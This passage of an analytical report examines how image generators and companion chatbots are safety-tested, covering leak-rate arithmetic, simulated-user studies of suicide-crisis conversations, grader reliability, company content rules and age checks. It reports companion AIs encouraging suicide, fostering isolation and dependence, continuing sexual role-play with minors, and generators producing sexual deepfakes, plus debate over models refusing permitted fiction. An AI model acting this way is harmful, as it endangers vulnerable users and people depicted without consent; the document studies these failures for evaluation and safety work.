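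The formula also assumes independent tests, and running the same prompt again adds less information than writing a new one. In the thinking-mode test of Images 2.0, OpenAI produced its 6,944 images by running the same 3,112 prompts more than once. The repeats helped measure the filters, because the first run had produced too few violating images, but they could not reveal a weakness that only a different prompt would trigger.

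Even a small leak rate matters at the scale of a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, or more than half a billion a day. The cards do not say how many requests break the rules, so take a purely hypothetical share of 1 in 1,000, or 500,000 violating requests a day, with one picture per request. At Sunburst's overall leak rate:

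500,000 × 1.09% = 5,450 harmful images a day

That is about 2 million a year. Even 1,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would still mean 1,500 a day. Not all of these would be sexual, since the overall rate covers every category.

At the same scale, filters that wrongly blocked 1% of allowed requests would stop about 5 million legitimate pictures a day, roughly ten for every harmful request they caught. A company under commercial pressure will notice those 5 million quickly because users complain or leave, but the people in the 5,450 harmful pictures may not be customers at all.

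### Test prompts and real requests

The calculation above applies a test result to real traffic, but OpenAI warns that its test prompts, which it wrote to be difficult, do not represent that traffic. Many real violating requests are probably cruder and easier to catch, so the true leak rate is probably lower.

Other differences between testing and real use raise the chance of a harmful picture. Real users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful picture. Users also learn from each other, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. They share wording that works, as they did in the Telegram group behind the Taylor Swift images, so thousands of people may soon be using one successful prompt.

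The overall leak rate also depends on the mix of requests, because it is an average over the categories the testers chose, weighted by how many prompts they wrote for each. If a trend for undressing photos spreads on a social network, as happened with Grok's image editor on X, nearly all of the violating requests may suddenly belong to one category. The relevant figure is then the leak rate for that kind of edit, since an average that includes gore and political satire is little help.

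Developers can narrow the gap by using what they learn after launch. Google bases some of its quality tests for new image models on popular uses of earlier ones. OpenAI draws on its study of harms in production and now gives more weight to the actual harm in an output than to whether the request matches a forbidden category. Both methods work best for a product that resembles an existing one. A company that adds an image editor to a new setting, such as the reply box of a social network, has no past requests from there to study, so it would learn more from a small trial than from another thousand invented prompts.

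### Testing for images that are illegal to make

For most harms, testers can request forbidden images and examine the output. They cannot safely do this with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing CSAM is a crime in most places. Where the law covers AI-generated imagery, a test that breaks the safeguards creates illegal material on a company computer, and the tester's good motive is not necessarily a defence.

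Developers can use several substitutes, each of which leaves something untested:

- They can send forbidden requests to the prompt check alone, with the image generator disconnected. This measures refusals but not what the generator would draw if a request got through.
- They can test the ingredients separately, for example whether the model will draw nude adults and whether it can make a face look younger. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but the test cannot confirm it.
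- They can try nudification on pictures of consenting or invented adults, and assume that a safeguard that fails there might also fail for a teenager.
- They can test a detector on real CSAM that an authorised body holds.

OpenAI used the last of these for an image classifier and published the classifier's model card on 16 November (OpenAI, 2026). The company trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse online. Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card as the first of its kind. The card also shows a serious weakness in the classifier, whose main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Other makers may have the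 same problem, but outsiders cannot check because those makers publish no such cards.

Detecting newly generated images requires a classifier because the standard alternative, hash matching, only compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of material that investigators have already identified. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company uses both methods, including a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on uploads.

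Fewer than five commercial classifiers can look for previously unknown CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. The article recommends that their makers report results for photographs and AI-generated images separately. This would especially help developers of image generators, because a detector trained on photographs may do worse on synthetic images. Even a perfect detector would only let a company catch CSAM after it is generated, and would not measure how readily the generator produces it.

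The UK government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Even after the bill passed, a company could not begin testing until ministers had authorised it. US federal law had no equivalent scheme at the time, so an American developer that tested a model for CSAM risked breaking the laws against producing and possessing it.

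## How is a companion persona tested?

Relational harm builds up over many replies, so testers of a companion persona need to score whole conversations. They cannot ethically test a chatbot on people in crisis, so one language model usually simulates the user and another grades the transcript. Either model can distort the result.

### Why single replies are a poor guide

Suppose 1% of a companion's replies are harmful. A test of single replies would give it a score of 99%, which sounds excellent, but a devoted user can easily exchange 100 messages with a companion in a few days. If each reply fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

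1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent trials has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate per trial to about 1 in 10,000.

The formula assumes that every reply has the same chance of failing, p, and that one failure does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds for a chatbot, because a character that has started to agree with a bleak plan tends to keep agreeing. In a very long chat, the software may also drop the oldest messages, perhaps including the one in which the user first mentioned suicide. Both effects raise p as the conversation goes on, so the risk can be higher than the formula gives.

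If failures cluster in a few conversations, however, fewer users encounter one than the formula predicts, and those users encounter several each. This happened with GPT-5.5 in MIRROR-Eval, the suicide-crisis test that Liao and colleagues ran for Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation. If these had been scattered at random, about 88% of its conversations would have contained at least one, but only 48% did.

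*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how conversation length affects harmful behaviour. (The two studies have different lead authors who share a surname.) Ten language models played companion characters in conversations of four lengths. On average, the models showed the harmful behaviour under test in 9.8% of one-turn conversations, 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

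With the one-turn figure as input, the formula predicts that 51% of conversations will go wrong within seven turns, far more than actually did. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a simulated user with only one message has to press its point immediately. Only about 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations went wrong at the first reply. With that figure, the formula gives 28%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The match is partly luck, since the risk per turn rose at first and then fell, probably because the weakest combinations of model and scenario had already failed. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 84% did so after the first reply, which a single-reply test does not cover.

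### How a simulated user works

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) applied the method to Replika. Earlier research had linked companion apps to risks for people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or eating disorders, and for incels, men in online communities built around resentment of women. Language models drafted detailed descriptions of such people, including their past, personality and way of talking, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable. This produced nine user personas: a man and a woman for each condition, and one male incel.

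A free conversation may never reach a dangerous subject, so each persona also needs a risk scenario. Juneja and Lomidze wrote four scenarios for each group. In one, a persona with post-traumatic stress wants support for drinking every night to keep flashbacks away. Five more scenarios, such as handing over bank details, applied to all personas, bringing the total to 25.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote the persona's messages. A checking program scored how well each one fitted the character and sent about a quarter of them back for rewriting. A script typed the messages into the live Replika app through paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each persona first spent 40 exchanges on small talk, because companion apps often behave differently with a new account, and then went through its scenarios for up to 15 turns each.

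In the last step, OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled every Replika reply as harmful or harmless, taking into account the message before it. The researchers labelled 250 replies by hand to check how often GPT-5's labels matched theirs.

MIRROR-Eval follows the same steps, with six personas that draw on Singaporean suicide research and sometimes write in Singlish, the local variety of English. The personas talked to the public versions of six products, so the test also covers any hidden filters.

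CompanionSafe tests only the underlying models, without the memory, filters and system prompts of a real companion app. Liao, Li and colleagues gave each model a card describing a character and its relationship with the user, then ran 1,300 combinations of user, character and scenario, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. This makes it easy to compare models under equal conditions.

### What the three studies found

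In the Replika study, the grader labelled 15.2% of all 1,674 replies harmful, small talk included, and roughly 18% of those in the risk scenarios. About 91% of Replika's replies supported the user or mirrored what the user had said, and fewer than 5% changed the subject or set a boundary. The harm rarely came from hostility. Support is usually welcome after a bad day at work, but when a persona said it intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika told a depressed persona who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

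The rate of harmful replies varied widely by subject. It was 62.5% in two of the four eating-disorder scenarios and zero in the scenarios written for people with anxiety. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Character.AI, the grader labelled 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful.

The table shows the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation for each product in MIRROR-Eval at the test's two stages, one involving passing thoughts of suicide and one involving an explicit plan. The last column combines both stages.

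| Product | Passing thoughts | Explicit plan | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 15 | 20 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 11 | 21 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 12 | 18 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 6 | 18 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 15 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | under 2 | under 2 | 10.0% |

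The products differed most in conversations about an explicit suicide plan. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better once the danger was obvious, whereas Grok and the companion apps did worse. Each of Grok's conversations at this stage contained at least five harmful behaviours. In 71% of the companion apps' conversations, the app glorified suicide, encouraged the next step or gave information about methods. The companion apps referred users to crisis help in 17.9% of conversations at this stage, up from 5.4% at the earlier stage, while the general-purpose chatbots did so in 96.7%.

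Testing the shipped product also exposed a weakness that testing the model alone would have missed. In one conversation with Character.AI's best-friend persona, a content filter didn't interrupt until turn 18, long after the user had begun to describe a plan, and at turn 19 the character continued as it had before the interruption.

The two studies of Replika disagree about how it responds to suicidal users, the subject that matters most. Juneja and Lomidze's grader found no harmful replies when a persona was actively considering suicide, while MIRROR-Eval counted 18 harmful behaviours per conversation about an explicit plan. The app may have changed between the tests. The studies also define harm differently. More than half of Replika's 18 behaviours fell into two fairly subtle categories, taking the place of professional care and minimising the problem, which a grader choosing only between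 harmful and harmless might miss. I would treat Replika's handling of suicidal users as a serious concern, but its failure rate is uncertain.

CompanionSafe found that, when models were given the same characters, the rate of harmful conversations averaged over the four lengths ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Even the safest models had trouble with harms that exist only within a relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never produced ordinary forbidden content, but it failed 27% of the tests for infidelity, such as a romantic companion declaring its love for someone else. Infidelity is much less serious than encouraging suicide, but it could hurt an attached user, and a standard list of forbidden requests would not include it.

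### How realistic are the simulated users?

The choice of simulated user can change the result more than the choice of product. In a smaller trial, Liao, Li and colleagues tested the same three models with four simulated users. The average failure rate was 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash for the main study because it provoked the most failures. This is sensible for a stress test, but the main study's figure of 28.1% at seven turns therefore does not estimate what ordinary users experience.

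The models that play users also have safety training, and some refuse to play a person who wants to die. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it rarely broke character, though the most cooperative model may not be the most realistic. They also had each persona fill in a standard questionnaire for its condition, and all of them scored in the severe or clinical range. This is a weak check, since a model that has just read a description of a depressed person can easily choose answers that fit. The psychologist's review is better evidence, but it covered the descriptions and not the conversations.

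Real people are also less direct than the personas. In the Replika study, 37% of the labels on the personas' messages were for harmful beliefs and 11% for intentions to do something risky. A real user might talk about football for weeks before mentioning either. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns for MIRROR-Eval because most of their trial conversations had settled into a pattern by turn 15, but this may reflect how two language models talk to each other more than how a person talks to a companion.

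Stamatis and Hull (2026) argue that it is unknown how closely simulated test sets for mental health match the way people really write. They supplemented four published tests with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations with a product built for mental health support. The lead authors work for Slingshot AI, a company in that field, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison, but their criticism is sound. However, an audit of real conversations can only find harm after it has reached someone, so it cannot replace a test before release.

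### How reliable are the graders?

Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 replies themselves, and their grader agreed with them on 86.8%. About 85% of all the replies were harmless, so if these 250 had the same mix, a grader that labelled every reply harmless would have scored about 85%. Judging the grader requires knowing how many harmful replies it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged.

For MIRROR-Eval, the six experts reviewed only the category definitions, and just four agreed with the one for "substituting professional care". Liao and colleagues revised the definitions after the review. The professional-care category accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' harmful behaviours at the explicit-plan stage, more than any other. Without it, the companion apps would still rank worse than GPT-5.5, with more than ten times as many harmful behaviours at that stage.

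CompanionSafe has the best-checked grader. People labelled 390 conversations, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.95 for agreement with them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This task was easy, though, because the grader only had to look for one specified behaviour in each conversation. When Claude Sonnet 5 later had to judge individual replies against all 13 kinds of harm, it matched labels derived from its own earlier judgments only 72% of the time.

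According to Platformer, the physicians and psychologists who advised OpenAI disagreed with each other as much as 29% of the time on whether a reply to a user in a mental health crisis was desirable, so a grader cannot always agree with all of them.

### A filter trained on failed conversations

Liao, Li and colleagues also used their failed conversations to train CompanionGuard, a safety classifier for companion chats. They found the first harmful reply in each failed conversation, then labeled the conversation up to and including that reply as unsafe and the same conversation cut off one reply earlier as safe. The classifier therefore had to learn what changed between the two. They trained it from Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on 16,846 such examples.

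CompanionGuard caught about 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones in 857 examples held back for testing. Meta's original classifier did much worse and barely detected relational harms such as control or manipulation. Blocking 27% of acceptable replies would make an app unusable, but the safe examples were unusually difficult because each came from a conversation that was about to go wrong.

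CompanionGuard, a filter trained on simulated users, performed much worse on real conversations. Its published scores imply that, in one collection of 1,391 real companion chats, it caught only about a third of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. It did better on a second collection, of Replika chats that users had posted on Reddit. A developer could still use such a filter as one layer among several.

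### What developers publish

Six months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, and another for replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An October update to ChatGPT's default model raised the share of acceptable replies from 50.7% to 97.6% on the first test and from 27.3% to 92.6% on the second. OpenAI built both tests from cases its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not reflect normal use.

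Human experts found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. OpenAI reported that they found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in 677 difficult mental health conversations. The automated test compared the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the automated score alone. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release testing.

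The early tests used fixed conversations. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that these were typically very long chats containing bad replies from older models, and that the new model had to write the next message. Such tests show whether a model can recover when a conversation is already going badly, but not whether it would have let the conversation get that far.

OpenAI later added simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives these shares of acceptable messages:

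| Simulated-user test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% |

The scores are for individual messages rather than whole conversations, so the arithmetic at the start of this section applies. If each message about self-harm had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, 37% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure. That figure would be lower if failures clustered in the same conversations, and these simulated users are deliberately difficult. Still, a message score of nearly 98% is compatible with MIRROR-Eval's finding that 48% of GPT-5.5's conversations contained some harmful behaviour.

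In the same card, OpenAI also estimates that about 1 in 10,000 GPT-5.4 replies would break the rules on emotional reliance in normal use. To get this figure, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. This is the most realistic of OpenAI's published tests because the users are real. But GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5.4 would make a user more dependent over several months.

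OpenAI runs most of these tests on the underlying model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the main tests leave out system-level safeguards so that the model has to meet the standard by itself. The tests for users under 18 run with the teen protections switched on, so they better reflect the finished product. They include emotional reliance, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better on them than its predecessor. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

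In late September, OpenAI extended the card to cover dots, its always-on personal agents, which can contact users by text message and email. The added tests mostly cover security, permissions and monitoring. Surprisingly, the appendix lists none for emotional reliance, even though each agent stays with one person all day.

xAI reports a low failure rate for Grok 4.5 on self-harm prompts, while an earlier version, Grok 4.3, did poorly on the Singaporean test MIRROR-Eval. The new model may be better, but the two tests differ in their prompts, length and definition of failure, so their results cannot show how much Grok has improved.

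MIRROR-Eval compares products from Google, Anthropic and Character.AI under equal conditions, which a company's tests of its own models cannot do. None of the three studies tested Meta's AI characters. MIRROR-Eval also tested Grok, but in its default mode, so Grok's poor result does not cover Ani or xAI's other companions.

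## What content is allowed, and how are the limits enforced?

Developers test their chatbots against their own rules, so a product can pass every test and still produce material that another company forbids. The rules are either usage policies, which set out what customers may not do, or output standards, which define what the model should and should not produce. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its usage policy. Google and OpenAI publish both kinds of rules. xAI's public rules on sexual content are mainly a usage policy, and Meta keeps its detailed output standards internal.

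### The rules of six companies

The table summarises the companies' rules on four matters. A dash means that no specific public rule is known.

| Company | Sexual content for adults | Sexual or romantic chat with minors | Images of real people | Edits of uploaded photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No general ban | Bans sexualising children; no specific rule on romance | Bans pornographic likenesses and deceptive impersonation | Bans undressing people or showing them in a sexual context |
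| OpenAI | No general ban in the usage policy, but ChatGPT has no erotica mode | Banned, including romantic role-play | Consent needed if the result could pass as real | Explicit consent needed |
| Google | Banned, with allowance for art, education and science | Bans sexualising children; no specific rule on romance | Bans intimate images without consent and deceptive impersonation | Same rules as for other images |
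| Meta | Current standards not public | Banned; teenagers lost access to AI characters in early 2026 | Characters based on real people need their consent | – |
| Character.AI | Bans pornography and nudity | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Bans impersonation without permission | – |
| Replika | Allowed | Adults only | – | – |

xAI publishes its current rules under its new name, as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Since 14 August this policy has explicitly banned "undressing or nudifying real persons", along with any other change to a person's likeness that puts them in "an intimate or sexual context". The January 2025 version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner". Someone who put a stranger in a bikini could have argued that the result was not pornographic, and the new wording makes that argument much harder. But SpaceXSI's *Terms of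 Service* (2026) do not apply to Grok on X, where people accept X's terms instead. The same company therefore offers Grok under two different contracts.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require consent for the use of someone's likeness only when the result "could confuse authenticity", which leaves room for obvious satire. The company's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter, prohibiting users from editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this prohibits brightening a friend's holiday photo without asking, so OpenAI can hardly enforce it in full.

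Google has the clearest ban on adult material. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out pornography and erotic content. The company considers artistic or educational context, however, and admits that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users from creating content for sexual gratification. Google also bars AI apps whose main purpose is sexual gratification from its Play store, which may give companion developers a reason to offer sexual content as one feature among many.

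Character.AI also bans pornographic content and nudity, according to a copy of its community guidelines that ConductAtlas (2026) archived in May. Replika allows sexual conversation and erotic role-play, which is why the app is rated adults-only, according to the online-safety group Internet Matters. A rule about what users may request has limited value here because, as the Welsh government's education site Hwb warns, Replika's characters can start sexual conversations themselves.

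Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting is an example of xAI's looser approach. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* reports that an xAI employee wrote on X during the tool's launch in August 2025 that this mode "can do nudity". Early users found that they could make videos with nudity, though it was slightly tricky. Grok Imagine also generally depicted real people, including celebrities, but it refused to show President Trump pregnant. xAI restricts the setting by age, and PC Gamer reports that it has since added safeguards and a paywall. A paywall reduces the number of users but doesn't establish whether the people depicted consented.

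### Meta's internal standards

Meta's leaked rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", shows how staff turn general principles into detailed instructions. Its more than 200 pages defined which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, says the rules allowed a bot to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you ...", but not to describe a child under 13 in terms that suggested sexual desirability.

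The standards described the limits of acceptable behaviour and did not present every permitted reply as a good one. Even so, whoever wrote them had considered those limits carefully and judged romantic talk with a child acceptable. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Edward Markey pointed out that the standards repeatedly used children as examples, even though Meta supposedly bars them from its platforms. He urged the company to keep all minors away from its chatbots.

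The rules for pictures of real people were stricter. Staff were to reject requests for Taylor Swift "completely naked". If a user asked for a picture of her topless, covering her breasts with her hands, the bot could instead draw her holding an enormous fish.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

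Later that month, Meta started training its bots to direct teenagers to expert resources on sensitive subjects and limited teenagers to a selected group of characters, according to PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report*. Business Insider then obtained an excerpt from the revised guidelines. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the new text bars romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the bot to play one. Without the second ban, an adult could use the bot to act out a romantic relationship with a child.

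In October 2025, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang said in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that film ratings for ages 13 and over had inspired how Meta's chatbots reply to teenagers. Six months later, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta added a note that the association had not rated or endorsed anything on Instagram.

In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico. Adults kept access to the characters. Teenagers lost the products built to have a personality but could still confide in Meta's general assistant.

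### Character.AI's rule for minors

Character.AI had already made a similar change to its main product. In late October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit until access ended. The company told Fortune (2025) that it wanted to set a precedent that "prioritizes teen safety". The American Bazaar noted that the decision followed several lawsuits over suicide and mental health problems among teenagers.

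Minors on Character.AI could still generate images, with safety limits, and reread old chats, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The platform also offers Stories, guided narratives in which the user's decisions affect the plot. Hwb describes Stories as designed for all users but especially teenagers.

Character.AI's rule removes the long private conversations in which relational harm develops, whereas most safeguards try to catch individual harmful replies. It should therefore work even against harms that no filter detects. But it only applies to users the company identifies as teenagers, and they can move to another app. Character.AI has published no known figures on how many teenagers it failed to identify or how many moved to other apps.

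### The argument over adult content

The case for allowing sexual content starts with adults' freedom. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the US Constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults. It adds that people depicted in fake images may already be able to sue the users responsible and, in limited cases, the developer. Constitutional protection would limit what governments can ban, but it would not oblige a company to offer erotica.

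In draft guidance from 2024, OpenAI argued more broadly that people should be free to use its tools "as they see fit", provided they follow its usage policies (reported by Brown, 2024). Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, warned against excessive caution in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, pointing to all the ideas and useful work that never appear because a company feared the worst case. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) highlighted her principle that lab employees should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create.

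This argument is especially persuasive for fiction. A love scene between two invented adults exposes no real person, and a filter that blocks it hinders the novelist. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user complained that ChatGPT refused material that the company's rules appeared to allow. The user called for an adult mode with age checks.

Opponents doubt that companies can keep such material away from children. Common Sense Media found that Grok asked only for a self-reported birth date at sign-up, and that xAI did not enforce its rule that users aged 13 to 17 need parental permission. A child could therefore use a feature meant for adults by entering a false date.

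Allowing some sexual content also makes illegal content harder to detect. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to recognise nudity, but one that allows nude adults also has to assess whether each person is over 18, whether they are real and whether they consented. Often, none of this can be determined from the picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that companies without a hard line face "a more complex problem with more gray areas". In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated CSAM.

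A third objection concerns dependence. Common Sense Media reports that Grok's companions engage in erotic role-play, may act jealous and send notifications to bring users back. Sexual content can also be used to sell subscriptions. Mohammad Namvarpour of Drexel University and colleagues examined more than 150,000 reviews of Replika and found about 800 that described unwanted sexual content, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. Some users said that the character had teased them with intimacy available only to subscribers. The 800 are about 0.5% of the reviews, but reviewers are not a random sample of users, so this is not the share of users affected.

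Intimate chats also leave records. The law scholar Andelka Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that the sensitive data Character.AI has collected could be sold or licensed after its bankruptcy filing. She is writing about companion apps in general, but sexual conversations are among the most sensitive records they could hold.

Users tend to apply sexual fantasy tools to real people. In June 2026, months after xAI pledged to crack down, WIRED found sexual images of celebrities and a politician among public Grok Imagine creations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

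I think the case for allowing adult content is good for text about fictional adults and poor for photorealistic editing, where the user's freedom harms other people. The worry about users becoming dependent is only partly about sex, since xAI's instruction to Ani to be possessive would be a problem even if the character never undressed.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Companies enforce these rules with several layers of safeguards, starting with filtering the training data. Developers remove sexual or illegal pictures before training, so the model has fewer examples to learn from and is worse at producing such images, even for users who get past every later filter. But a model can combine things it learned separately, such as adult nudity and children's faces. The filter also makes mistakes, and training collections are huge. If it missed 1% of 10 million sexual pictures, 100,000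 would remain.

None of the six companies is known to have published an error rate for this step. A company that wants to sell sexual content also has less reason to filter its data, and by summer 2025 xAI had stopped telling its teams to skip sexual material.

Developers train the model to refuse forbidden requests or answer them harmlessly, as in the fish example in Meta's standards. A trained model considers the whole request, so it can recognise a bad intention in unfamiliar wording. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, this training helped thinking mode produce violating pictures less than a third as often as standard mode, before any filtering. Refusals can weaken in a long conversation, or when the system prompt conflicts with the training, as in the audit of Grok 4.20.

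Safety classifiers can check the prompt or the finished picture. A prompt check can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it, but it may miss disguised wording. An output check can catch harm that the prompt did not reveal, but it cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented.

Two checks are most useful when they make different mistakes. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the prompt check missed 156 of 685 violating pictures and the image check missed 87. If the misses were independent, the expected number that slipped past both would be

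685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. The two checks therefore had largely separate weaknesses, and adding the second gave nearly the full benefit. A third check would help less if it shared the weaknesses of the first two.

Classifiers for companion chats are much less accurate. CompanionGuard, for example, missed about two-thirds of the harmful conversations in one collection of real chats.

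### Blocking the likeness of a real person

Famous people are the easiest for a company to protect, because it can list their names and compare pictures with known faces. It then has to decide whether to list people by default or only when they ask. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, it chose an opt-out list for public figures, partly because Jang and her colleagues did not want to judge who was important enough to protect. This suits a politician with a press office, but a private person may never learn that opting out is possible.

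OpenAI's permissive rules caused problems again that autumn, when people used its video generator Sora 2 to make fake videos of historical figures and dead celebrities. Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies objected. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI issued new policies in response.

For uploaded photos, a company can ask the user to confirm that everyone shown has agreed. OpenAI took this approach with Sora, according to *Creating with Sora safely*, which it published in March 2026, around the time it decided to shut the app. Asking for confirmation may make an honest user stop and think, and it gives the company grounds to ban anyone who lies. But someone who intends to humiliate a classmate will tick the box anyway.

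Reviews before publication have also missed banned characters. Meta bans characters based on real people without their consent and said it reviewed characters before release. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots* reports that NBC News found about two dozen user-made characters that broke Meta's rules, including some depicting celebrities. The number of characters Meta correctly rejected is unknown, so this finding gives no error rate.

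A ban on sexual edits of anyone who looks real would protect private people without requiring a list of faces. It would also block some harmless requests from people editing their own photos. I think that is justified for nudification, since the software cannot distinguish the owner of a photo from a stranger.

### Establishing a user's age

Rules for minors depend on age assurance. Asking for a birthday identifies only the children who answer truthfully, but estimating age from behaviour can identify some of the others. Meta applies its teen protections to people who claim to be adults but whom its software flags as possible teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced a similar system for ChatGPT, which gives users the under-18 version whenever their age is uncertain and lets adults verify their age. OpenAI's principles for that version restrict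 romantic role-play with teenagers.

Character.AI estimates age partly from the characters a user chooses, and uses its own tool alongside outside services such as Persona. If those are not enough, it may use facial recognition or a government identity document, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). The early steps inconvenience few people but give weaker evidence than documents, which require the company or its contractor to handle sensitive data.

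Neither Mosseri and Wang nor OpenAI gives an error rate for these systems. The only figure to have surfaced is the 12% that the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI's tool. Suppose that this is the share of minors who pass as adults. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 10% of a product's million users are minors and that the tool wrongly flags 5% of adults:

- 100,000 minors × 12% = 12,000 treated as adults
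- 100,000 minors × 88% = 88,000 correctly flagged
- 900,000 adults × 5% = 45,000 wrongly flagged

About a third of the 133,000 flagged accounts would belong to adults, who must either accept the teenage version or prove their age. Because OpenAI assumes that uncertain users are under 18, it should miss fewer minors but flag more adults.

Some people oppose universal checks because of these drawbacks. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device. Apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to hand over documents, but the flag would miss every child whose parents had not switched it on, probably including many who most need protection.

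A product can also fail to act on a user's stated age, even though acting on it requires no identity check. According to BroBible's *‘Emotional Companion’ AI Chatbot Accused Of Sexually Harassing Users, Including Minors*, Namvarpour and colleagues found reports that Replika often continued sexual role-play after users had disclosed that they were minors.

### Crisis help, time limits and parents

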